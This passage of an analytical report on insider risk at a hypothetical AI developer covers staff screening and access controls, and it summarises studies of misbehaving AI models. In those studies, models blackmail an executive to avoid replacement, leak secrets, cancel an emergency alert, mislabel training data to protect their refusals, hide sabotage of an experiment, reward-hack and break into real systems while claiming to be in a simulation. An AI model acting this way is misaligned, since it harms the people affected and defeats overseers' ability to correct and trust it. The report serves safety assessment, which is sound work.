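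The 90 and 2 per cent figures are also generous. Martin and Mercer write that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of insider risk in people. Calder could not measure its own screen's accuracy, because it would have needed to test the screen on many known insiders. The table uses invented numbers of malicious people to show how the result changes with a weaker screen and with smaller groups.

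| Group screened | Malicious people | Screen catches / wrongly flags | Malicious people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 5 | 90% / 2% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| All 5,000 staff, weaker screen | 5 | 50% / 5% | 2.5 | 250 | 1% |
| 260 staff with the most access | 2.6 | 90% / 2% | 2.3 | 5 | 31% |
| 50 staff whom colleagues have referred | 2 | 90% / 2% | 1.8 | 1 | 65% |

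Screening works far better in a group where malice is more common. Spies may be more common among the people with the most access, because foreign states want what those people can reach, but nobody knows how much more common. Even if malice were no more common there than elsewhere, screening only these 260 people would produce five false alarms instead of 100.

The last row is probably too optimistic, because colleagues tend to refer people for quarrels, odd hours and broken rules, and a screen built on the critical path would count the same things again. If the screen wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the innocent people referred, the malicious share of those flagged would fall from 65 to about 16 per cent.

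Frequent screening can increase the number of people wrongly flagged. If Calder ran its screen every month and the errors fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag about 1,075 people in a year, more than a fifth of the company. In practice the screen would tend to flag the same people repeatedly, which would lower the total but be harder on those people.

A flag should therefore lead only to a review. The reviewer should start with ordinary explanations, such as a deadline that accounts for the late nights or a new project that accounts for the downloads, and check them against records before interviewing anyone. The person's manager does not need to know at this stage. If the explanation holds, Calder should close the matter and delete the flag so that false alarms don't build up in an innocent person's file. At two working days per review, 104 flags would occupy one investigator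 for most of a year. If the accuracy figures were true, a good chance of finding four or five malicious insiders would justify that time, but it would not justify dismissing 104 people.

Nor does the absence of a flag clear anyone, since on these figures the screen misses one malicious person in ten.

### Privacy and nationality

A thorough search for motive needs information that most people would not willingly give an employer. The critical path includes anxiety, depression, drinking, debt, bereavement and the behaviour of relatives. Allen and colleagues note that details such as marital problems are hard to collect for practical and ethical reasons, and that some organisations will not be comfortable with heavy monitoring. Such a search can also weaken security. If Calder's staff believe that seeing a psychiatrist will raise their risk score, some will stop going, and the company will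 have more distressed employees and know less about them.

Shaw and Sellers propose the critical path mainly for assessing employees who have already come to the attention of security staff, so most of the workforce would not be assessed. They recommend more specialised scales for particular risks. Delaney and colleagues likewise ask for aggregate statistics on flagged staff, and only as far as employment and privacy law allow.

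Nationality is harder to assess. Shaw and Sellers treat travel to or emigration from places associated with an adversary as a potential indicator. Their example is Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. They cite her summers with family in Puerto Rico, which is part of the United States, and her year of college in Madrid. This travel seems significant only because we know she spied.

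Suppose 500 of Calder's staff come from one country whose government steals technology, and two of the five malicious insiders are among them. Members of this group would be six times as likely to be malicious as other staff. Yet 498 of the 500 would be innocent, and an investigator who concentrated on them would miss three of the five insiders. This focus would also show a tenth of the workforce that Calder distrusts them, which could create the grievances it fears and drive away good researchers. Discrimination by national origin is also illegal in many places.

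Security practitioners reply that hostile states do put pressure on people through relatives who still live there, and that ignoring this would be negligent. The risk is real, but it is a reason to protect staff rather than suspect them. Calder can tell everyone with family in such countries what an approach tends to look like and where to get help. It should base suspicion on specific facts that count equally against anyone, such as an undisclosed post at a foreign company, unexplained payments, or hidden contact with an official. A rule on disclosing outside work, for example, would have applied to Ding whatever his nationality.

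### Whistleblowers

An employee who intends to expose wrongdoing may behave much like a spy, copying documents they don't need for their daily work, contacting outsiders and hiding what they are doing. The description of recent leakers as people who strongly objected to something at work and wanted to help also fits many whistleblowers. A screen that treats angry messages about the company's conduct as a warning sign will flag both groups.

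Deterring whistleblowers could do considerable harm at an AI developer. An engineer might discover that someone has altered a safety test so that a dangerous model passes it. If sending the results to a regulator is likely to trigger an insider investigation, the engineer may say nothing, and the company will lose a warning about sabotage. Whistleblowers are also among the few people who can reveal misconduct by executives, who may control the insider threat team and can use it against their critics. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people in the company, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

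Security staff can fairly reply that people who call themselves whistleblowers may be mistaken or have mixed motives, and that a disclosure can do great harm whatever its purpose. Allen and colleagues note that whistleblower laws generally don't protect people who leak classified information, and that the public was divided over Edward Snowden, who disclosed secret American surveillance.

The person who publishes model weights and the person who reports a falsified test may be equally sincere, so asking about motive will not settle such cases. Their conduct is easier to tell apart, and reviewers can ask what the person took, whether it bore on the alleged wrongdoing, and who received it. A few pages of test results sent to a regulator are very different from a terabyte of weights posted online. Calder should leave criticism of the company out of its screen, and somebody who doesn't report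 to the executives should review any case in which the person has raised a concern. Dealing with whatever troubled the whistleblower, as Renaud and colleagues advise, also removes a reason to go outside the company.

### Support and fair treatment

Treating people well might prevent some insider attacks. Allen and colleagues describe a growing interest in positive deterrence, which means raising job satisfaction and well-being to complement rules and surveillance. Organisational psychologists have studied both for decades. The critical path also supports this approach, since a company can change most of the stresses at work and all of its own bad responses.

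There is little direct evidence that treating staff better reduces attacks. Case histories such as that of the humiliated information officer suggest it might, but nobody knows what he would have done if he had been dismissed politely. Allen and colleagues also point out that attacks are so rare that a company cannot learn much from a year without one. If one person in 1,000 turned malicious and better treatment halved that rate, even a trial that caught every insider would need about 47,000 staff in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore look for intermediate measures, such as surveys of how vulnerable an organisation seems.

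Good treatment will not stop a committed foreign agent, and it may do little about a star engineer who plans to start a company. But its errors do much less harm than screening errors. When Calder offers debt advice, a fair hearing for complaints or a decent exit to someone who was never going to harm it, that person is better off. Calder can start with how it handles dismissals. It can end access when it gives the news, have someone the employee respects deliver it, and provide a way to appeal.

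## Assessing motive in AI systems

Graves (2026) argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that once an organisation gives an AI model tasks, access and discretion, it has to decide whether it can trust the model. She accepts that AI models don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, so her argument is a reply to the obvious objection that software has no motive to assess.

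For that decision, the assessor only needs to find a predictable tendency to act against the developer's intentions. Suppose Calder's model disables a safety test in 30 out of 100 runs where the test blocks its job, and leaves the test alone in runs where it doesn't. Calder then knows when to expect the problem and can take precautions. A single run that nobody can reproduce is much less informative.

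Delaney and colleagues expect motive to become the most important of the three factors for AI systems. As models gain skill and access, more of them will have the means and opportunity to do harm, so developers will depend increasingly on the models not being inclined to do it.

### Where a harmful tendency comes from

A model may have learned a goal that nobody chose, because developers reward behaviour in training and several goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests might also learn to resist the developer's attempts to change what it refuses.

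*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that a model may mislabel training data to influence how future models behave. Models were given 18 transcripts in which an AI system had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and were asked whether the system had complied. The correct answer was always no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4 per cent of the time when the prompt said that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train refusals out of future models. When the prompt said that "compliant" transcripts would be used as the bad examples, the error rate fell to 3.3 per cent. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Even with an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent of calls. These results give Calder a reason to check the grades if it uses its own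 model to grade training data.

Other harmful behaviour comes from a drive to finish a task, or to appear to have finished it. Training rewards completed tasks, so a model can learn to treat rules as obstacles. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. A model like this might delete the safety test to finish its task, even though it has no plan against Calder.

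A person can also plant the tendency. An employee might corrupt the training data to give a model a secret loyalty, or an outsider might hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. Sometimes the model goes along with a dishonest user. Lynch and colleagues put models on the laptop of a fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and wanted the evidence destroyed. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

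The source of a motive affects both the remedy and where the assessor should look. A drive to finish should weaken when an agent has an honest way to complete the task or to report failure. A learned goal may affect behavior even when nothing blocks the task. A planted instruction may have no effect until its trigger appears, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. The assessor should therefore also find out who was able to change the training data.

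### Kinds of evidence

Records of cheating are easy to collect because they come from ordinary training and testing. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the job. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which spoiled METR's measurement of its time horizon, is an example. It is direct evidence of a drive to appear to have finished the task, but not that the model would do anything worse, although the two may be connected. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2025 on an experimental model trained in real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. The paper's title attributes this to reward hacking. So if Calder's model starts to cheat more after an update,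 the assessor should repeat the other tests too.

Incidents in real use have the advantage of being unstaged. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and that Anthropic saw it aggressively acquire authentication tokens (digital passes that let a program into a system) during an internal pilot. Lynch and colleagues recall an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code, to press him to change his mind. Delaney and colleagues also count serious misbehaviour by another company's model as evidence, because it shows how hard alignment is in general. Calder's assessor should then explain why Calder's model would behave differently. But incident records rarely show how many chances to misbehave the model passed up, and this matters because three incidents in 1,000 opportunities are much more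 worrying than three in ten million.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. They might train a simple detector, called a probe, on the numbers recorded when a model lies and when it tells the truth, then run it on new cases. Anthropic has a method that partly translates the numbers into ordinary language. Graves describes a case in which Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the translation suggested that the model was considering how to avoid detection. Its answers alone might not have revealed this. But the translation is partial, and a probe that works on lies about geography may not work on lies about sabotage. Internal evidence is most useful as a reason to look harder at a particular behaviour.

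To find out how much any of these methods would miss, developers can test them on models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Researchers call these model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study. Suppose Calder gives 20 copies of its model different hidden tendencies, mixes them with 20 normal copies, and asks its testers to find the bad ones. They find 12 and wrongly accuse none, so the tests miss 40 per cent. If the assessor had put the chance of a hidden tendency in the real model at 10 per cent, a clean test result would reduce it to

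(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3 per cent

The result is useful but hardly conclusive. The figure is also rough, because tendencies that arise naturally may be harder to find than the ones Calder planted.

The remaining method is the staged scenario, sometimes called a honeypot, in which a model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against the developer. Researchers can change one detail at a time, which makes this the best way to find out what triggers a tendency.

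### The Agentic Misalignment study

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known experiment of this kind. It tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the agent learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair. In the espionage scenario, the agent works for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a competitor asks for confidential blueprints.

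The researchers varied two conditions. In some runs the emails said that a new model would replace Alex that day, and in others that Alex would definitely stay. In some runs Alex had instructions to serve American interests while the company was turning towards a "global perspective", and in others it had no assigned goal and no disagreement with the company. The researchers also ruled out milder options by having the emails imply that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that anyone who succeeded him would do the same.

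The table shows how often each model did the harmful act, as a percentage of 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement threat only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
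| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

No single figure describes a model's motive. GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail in 80 per cent of runs when it had a conflicting goal and never when it faced only replacement, while Opus 4 did so at a high rate in both cases. An assessor who tested only for blackmail would have judged Qwen3 fairly safe because it hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it usually leaked the blueprints.

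The control runs are the strongest part of the study. With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was a single run in 100 by Llama 4 Maverick. So the threat or the conflict led the models to misbehave, not merely having compromising emails and a way to use them. It is less clear why a threat alone was enough. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, some treated their loss as necessarily bad for the company, and some treated Kyle's affair as a reason to distrust him. Anthropic suspects a mixture of reasons.

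Opus 4 leaked documents under all eight goals the researchers gave it in the espionage scenario, though the rate ranged from 2 per cent for a goal of putting ethical principles first to 84 per cent for one about individual autonomy. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent and espionage from 96 to 75 per cent.

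In an even more artificial scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Anthropic first excluded models that cancelled the alert even when the scenario gave them no motive to let Kyle die, since they may have misunderstood the situation. Seven of the ten remaining models cancelled it in more than half of their runs.

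Finally, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. Over 500 runs, it called the situation a test in 64.8 per cent and real in 21.4 per cent. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those it called a test. This suggests that rates measured in tests may understate how often the model would blackmail in real use. But the researchers did not control what Opus 4 concluded, so something else about those runs could have led it both to call the situation real and to blackmail. A model's written conclusion may also differ from how it internally represents the situation.

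### Newer models

In May 2026 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, never blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Anthropic thinks the earlier models misbehaved mainly because nearly all their safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. In its view, when they acted as agents they fell back on what they had learned from text on the internet, which includes a lot of fiction about AI systems that resist being switched off. A longer account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), adds that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

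One set of experiments compared ways to correct misbehaviour in an AI model through training. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas they faced, worked just as well. The last result is the most encouraging because the training looked nothing like the test, so it is more likely to have changed the model's behaviour in general.

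The perfect scores call for some caution. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the evaluation. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so the training had hidden the problem rather than fixed it. Calder should therefore keep some of its scenarios away from the people who train its models. Anthropic says its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

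Lynch and colleagues also found new problems when they tested 14 recent models from six developers in new scenarios. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the team had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In one run it secretly made the experiment do nothing and reported success, then confessed when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models in this test never concealed interference in 200 runs, though each openly overrode the team at least twice.

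Another scenario resembles the problem of whistleblowing by staff. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered that its fictional employer was about to publish a misleading safety result. Management told it to drop the matter, and its attempts to contact outsiders failed. It then gave the evidence to a nervous employee and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. Its concern was legitimate, but it steered her into breaching confidentiality at the risk of her job. Models rarely sent confidential information outside the company on their own initiative. Opus 4.7 did so most often, in three of 20 runs.

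Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models on these figures. Twenty runs is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the scenarios using particular models, which makes the others look better.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

Critics say such experiments measure the scenario more than the model. The emails about Kyle reveal an affair and a deadline, and leave the model no other way out. Anthropic acknowledged that this might create a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because it seems too prominent to ignore. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation partly supports the critics, since they think Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. The researchers who ran the experiment had also repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, so the 96 per cent rate does not show how often people would encounter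 this behaviour at work.

Defenders say the tests are meant to find a tendency before it harms anyone. The Next Web (2026) answered the role-play argument by noting that a model only playing the villain would still send a real threat if it had a real email account, and the harm would be the same. Anthropic says it had seen no such blackmail in real use and did not expect it to be common.

Much of this disagreement concerns two different numbers, how often agents face situations like those in the scenarios and how often they misbehave when they do. Suppose Calder's agents complete a million tasks a month, and one task in 100,000 puts an agent in such a situation. If the model misbehaves in 20 per cent of these situations, Calder should expect ten of them and two incidents a month. The critics are right that the experiment supplies only the 20 per cent, and Calder would have to estimate the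 one in 100,000 from its own records. The 20 per cent is still worth knowing, as the defenders say, provided that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

### When a model recognises a test

Recognising a test could make a model look better than it is. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that internal analysis suggested Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing that down. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, though the suppression may also have disturbed other parts of the model. The 7 per cent rate is still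 far below Opus 4's 96 per cent.

Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse, if it misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the laboratory scenario might be a test, more often than any other model. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference far too small to show whether suspicion had any effect.

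Better evidence came from four accidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during cyber security exercises. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic had explained in July that they were not helpful-only versions, though they ran without the filters that block misuse in released products. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it believed everything was simulated.

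Anthropic at first largely accepted that explanation, but later changed its mind. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reporting on the September assessment after that change, still said that the environment had misled the model and the model had believed it. Anthropic's researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

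In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often in reruns that suggested the attack was not allowed. An internal research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then stopped when it discovered its mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since the model carried on in most reruns. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond the assigned task. On that reading, the motive was a reckless drive to finish it rather than a more sinister hidden goal, though the break-ins were still real.

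Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. In 2025, by contrast, Opus 4 had behaved worse in the runs it called real. An assessor therefore can't correct for test recognition by always raising or always lowering the measured rate.

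Calder can reduce the problem by building scenarios from its agents' real tasks, with the same tools and untidy files. It should report separate rates for runs in which the model calls the situation real, calls it a test or says neither. If its researchers can suppress the model's recognition of tests, it should also report the rate for runs in which they do so. Written statements about what the model believes should count as claims to check. If the rates differ widely, the assessor should give more weight to how the agents behave in ordinary work.

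Anthropic raised its own risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A one-word rating does not show which tendency the developer is worried about. Calder's entry for the model behind its 100 agents could instead record that the model sometimes breaks rules to finish a blocked task, that tests have found no wider goal but miss 40 per cent of the hidden tendencies planted to check the tests, and that nobody has yet examined who could have altered the model's training data.

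## Assessing opportunity: access, monitoring and approval

Calder decides who can open the folder that holds the weights, though it has little control over an engineer's skill or private loyalties. To assess opportunity, the assessor lists who can do what in a table, then tests whether the safeguards around that access work.

### An access table for staff

Calder might present the headcounts that Delaney and colleagues recommend for its newest internal model in a short table like this one. Some people belong to more than one group.

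| Access | What a malicious person could do with it | People now | After the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Get its help, except where it refuses | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Fine-tune it | Change how it behaves | 300 | 300 |
| Use a helpful-only version | Get its help with almost anything | 60 | 60 |
| Copy the weights | Take the model out of Calder's control | 200 | 20 |

The assessor should count everyone who could get access, including people who were never meant to have it. An administrator who can add accounts to the group that can copy weights belongs in the last row. Anyone in the fine-tuning row who can train a model on examples of their choice may be able to train away its refusals, so up to 360 people at Calder, rather than 60, might be able to use a model that refuses almost nothing. Calder could lower that number by testing each fine-tuned model before anyone uses it.

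Including contractors can greatly increase the number of people counted as having access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. These were not necessarily helpful-only models, since a model can still refuse because of its training. A table that listed only employees would have missed most of these people.

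### From 200 people to 20

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), based partly on interviews with 32 experts, describes five security levels for AI developers. At the third level, no more than 20 people can copy the weights. Others can work with the model in one of three ways. They can use a few functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns text. Up to 100 people can run any code on a server that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 can work directly on the weights in a sealed room, on machines with no outside connection, and can't bring devices in or out.

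Calder's assessor sorts the 200 people by what they do:

- 10 have changed jobs and no longer need any access;
- 30 keep the model running for users and need to restart servers, not read what is on them;
- 80 train and fine-tune models and can use the checked functions;
- 45 debug models or study their internal activity and can use the restricted server;
- 15 do similar work that needs the raw weights and move to the sealed room;
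- 20 keep the ability to copy.

The 60 people on the restricted server and in the sealed room would lose the most time. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals relies on full access to the weights, so Calder would have to rewrite some of its tools. If the 45 each lost two hours a week and the 15 each lost a day, the company would lose about 210 hours a week, the work of about five full-time researchers. Opening a data centre would also take longer, because several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy of the weights. An engineer who used to fix a failed server at night by copying the weights to a spare would have to wake someone to get approval first.

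In return, Calder reduces its exposure to malicious insiders. If one employee in 1,000 is malicious, the chance that at least one of 200 people is malicious is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18 per cent. For 20 people it is about 2 per cent. The real reduction is probably smaller, because a foreign intelligence service that learns of the change will concentrate on those 20 people. But Calder can look after and screen 20 people much more carefully than 200.

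RAND's experts disagreed about this measure in particular. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless the number of people with access is in the low tens. Others thought a limit that low was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thinks well-designed restricted access removes much of the conflict. That seems right for the 80 people who train models, but less so for the 15 in the sealed room.

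### An access table for agents

For agents, Delaney and colleagues ask whether a model can run commands or change code, with what privileges, how much of its code the company merges (adds to the working software) without human review, and whether it can extend its own access. All 100 of Calder's agents can write to both the code and data in its training systems. The table compares this access with what their tasks require.

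| Task | Agents | Write access the task needs | Changes accepted without human review | Permissions the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | 50 | Code only | 40% | Those of the engineer who started it |
| Watching training runs | 30 | None, only the power to stop and restart jobs | Makes none | Its own |
| Preparing training data | 20 | Data only | 100% | Its own |

Every agent has write access it doesn't need, which Calder can easily remove. Adding review takes more work. Suppose the 50 coding agents submit 10,000 changes a month, so that 4,000 go in without a person reading them. At 20 minutes each, reading those would take about 1,300 hours a month, or eight full-time reviewers. But if only 400 of them affect safety training, the grading of models or access controls, one reviewer could read all 400. The 20 agents in the data row are harder to review, because nobody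 could read everything they produce. Calder can at least record which agent made each file, check a random sample, and have people read any examples meant for safety training.

The last column is easy to overlook. If one of the 20 people who can copy the weights starts a coding agent that inherits their permissions, the agent can copy the weights too, so the count of 20 is too low. The logs may also show only the employee's name, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the employee or the agent acted. Calder should give each agent its own account, limit that account to the employee permissions the task needs, and close it when the task ends.

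The opposite problem arises when an agent has wider access than the person using it. An employee could ask it for documents they aren't allowed to open, much as Alfozan allegedly used an internal OpenAI tool to find out about executives' meetings. The agent should be able to retrieve only what the person asking is allowed to open.

The assessor should also note how long each agent works before anyone reviews its work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, because limited use had revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. A persistent model can solve harder problems, but it also has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

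### What each safeguard does and how to test it

Least privilege means giving each person or agent only the access that the work requires. A written policy is weak evidence of this, so the assessor can compare the permissions people hold with the ones they used in the last 90 days, and ask about any that went unused. Under RAND's third security level, nobody has permanent access to sensitive systems, so permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

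Logging records who did what, and monitoring means having a person or program read those records. RAND wants logs that people can add to but not edit, since an insider who can delete entries can hide what they did. To test monitoring, Calder's security team could copy harmless marked files on 20 occasions, without warning the staff on watch, and time the response. If the staff notice 16 of the copies, the detection rate is 80 per cent, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. Delaney and colleagues ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate of AI systems that monitor other AI systems. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has reason to visit, with an alert if anyone opens it, but says that many experts doubt such decoys work.

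Monitoring alone may be too slow to prevent theft. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitoring system detecting something worrying. If on-call staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. That is quick compared with the known staff cases, but Calder's terabyte of weights would pass through a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes.

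Limits on outgoing data slow down a theft, which gives monitoring more time to detect it. RAND gives the example of a server that lets out 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take 285 years. It advises developers to assume that a usable copy might be only a tenth of the full size, which would still take about 29 years. However, the limit has to apply to the total. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher might have an allowance of a gigabyte a month. Calder's 45 researchers could together take out 100 gigabytes in just over two months, although 45 people are unlikely to conspire. A hundred agents running the same model, each with that allowance, could take out as much in one month, and the assessor can't assume that they would act independently. Calder should therefore set one limit for all accounts together, such as RAND's suggested 1 per cent of the size of the weights per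 year, and test it by trying to send out a large dummy file. The experts disagreed about this safeguard too. Some called it extremely useful and nearly free, and others said it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

Multi-party authorisation works only if the second person reviews requests carefully. At RAND's third level, at least two people must approve a change to sensitive code, with no emergency option or alternative route that skips this step. The fourth level adds a delay, such as 24 hours, to give other staff time to see the change and object. Calder's assessor should look at past approvals. If approvers granted all 300 requests last quarter, half of them within ten seconds, they probably weren't reading them. The security team can confirm this by submitting a few requests that any careful approver would refuse. When agents act as approvers, the assessor should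 also check whether the second approver is a copy of the first.

Physical security matters most for secrets that people say aloud or show on a screen. RAND's third level requires at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints between any public space and the servers, frequent searches for intruders, and routine searches, perhaps monthly, for unauthorised devices. With monthly searches, a hidden recorder would stay in place for about 15 days on average, even if searchers never missed one. Calder might search its executive meeting rooms weekly and occasionally plant a dummy device to see whether the searchers find it.

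Independent testing checks access, monitoring and approval together. RAND recommends hiring an elite outside team and giving it employee credentials, the system's design and its code, so that it starts where an insider would. Delaney and colleagues add that some tests should assume the insider has help from a foreign intelligence service, and that tests of agents should give the model the access it has in normal use. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. Testers examine the layers separately, and the system fails the test if either layer fails.

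Reviewing a developer's documents is useful for assessing its reasoning, but testing its safeguards can reveal weaknesses that no document mentions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's reasoning using an unredacted version of the report. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This gives an assessor better evidence than a clean report from a tester who had only two days and no login.

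### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a developer's defences should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it means for insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not designed to stop them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Leaves them out, though they are among the biggest remaining risks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people can copy weights; two independent layers of defence |
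| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in routine operations | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Nobody has unsupervised physical access; eight layers |

A resentful employee acting alone falls under SL3, but Calder would need SL4 or SL5 to be reasonably confident of stopping an employee directed by a capable state. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

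These levels are rough benchmarks, and a developer can't reach one by averaging strong and weak protections. Excellent network security doesn't make up for a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine. RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about which measures contribute most to security. Calder should therefore treat "we meet SL3" as a description of what it has installed, and ask separately for test results.

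Two later documents extend the levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to research secrets, which Calder added to its list of assets after studying the staff cases. A company can keep weights locked away in a few places, but a training method is in code, messages and people's heads, and someone can give it away in a short conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know the whole of any secret. This becomes a formal requirement at the third of the paper's five levels. The top two could involve isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

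The other document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), sets out 43 controls that build on RAND's top security level, which it aims to reach by 2028 or 2029. The standard starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because those take years to prepare. The threats it covers include misaligned models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out.

### What developers have said about their defences

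Developers don't usually announce their RAND security level. *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, mentions that some weights are still on researchers' laptops. A developer that keeps weights on laptops falls short of SL2, which allows them only on servers.

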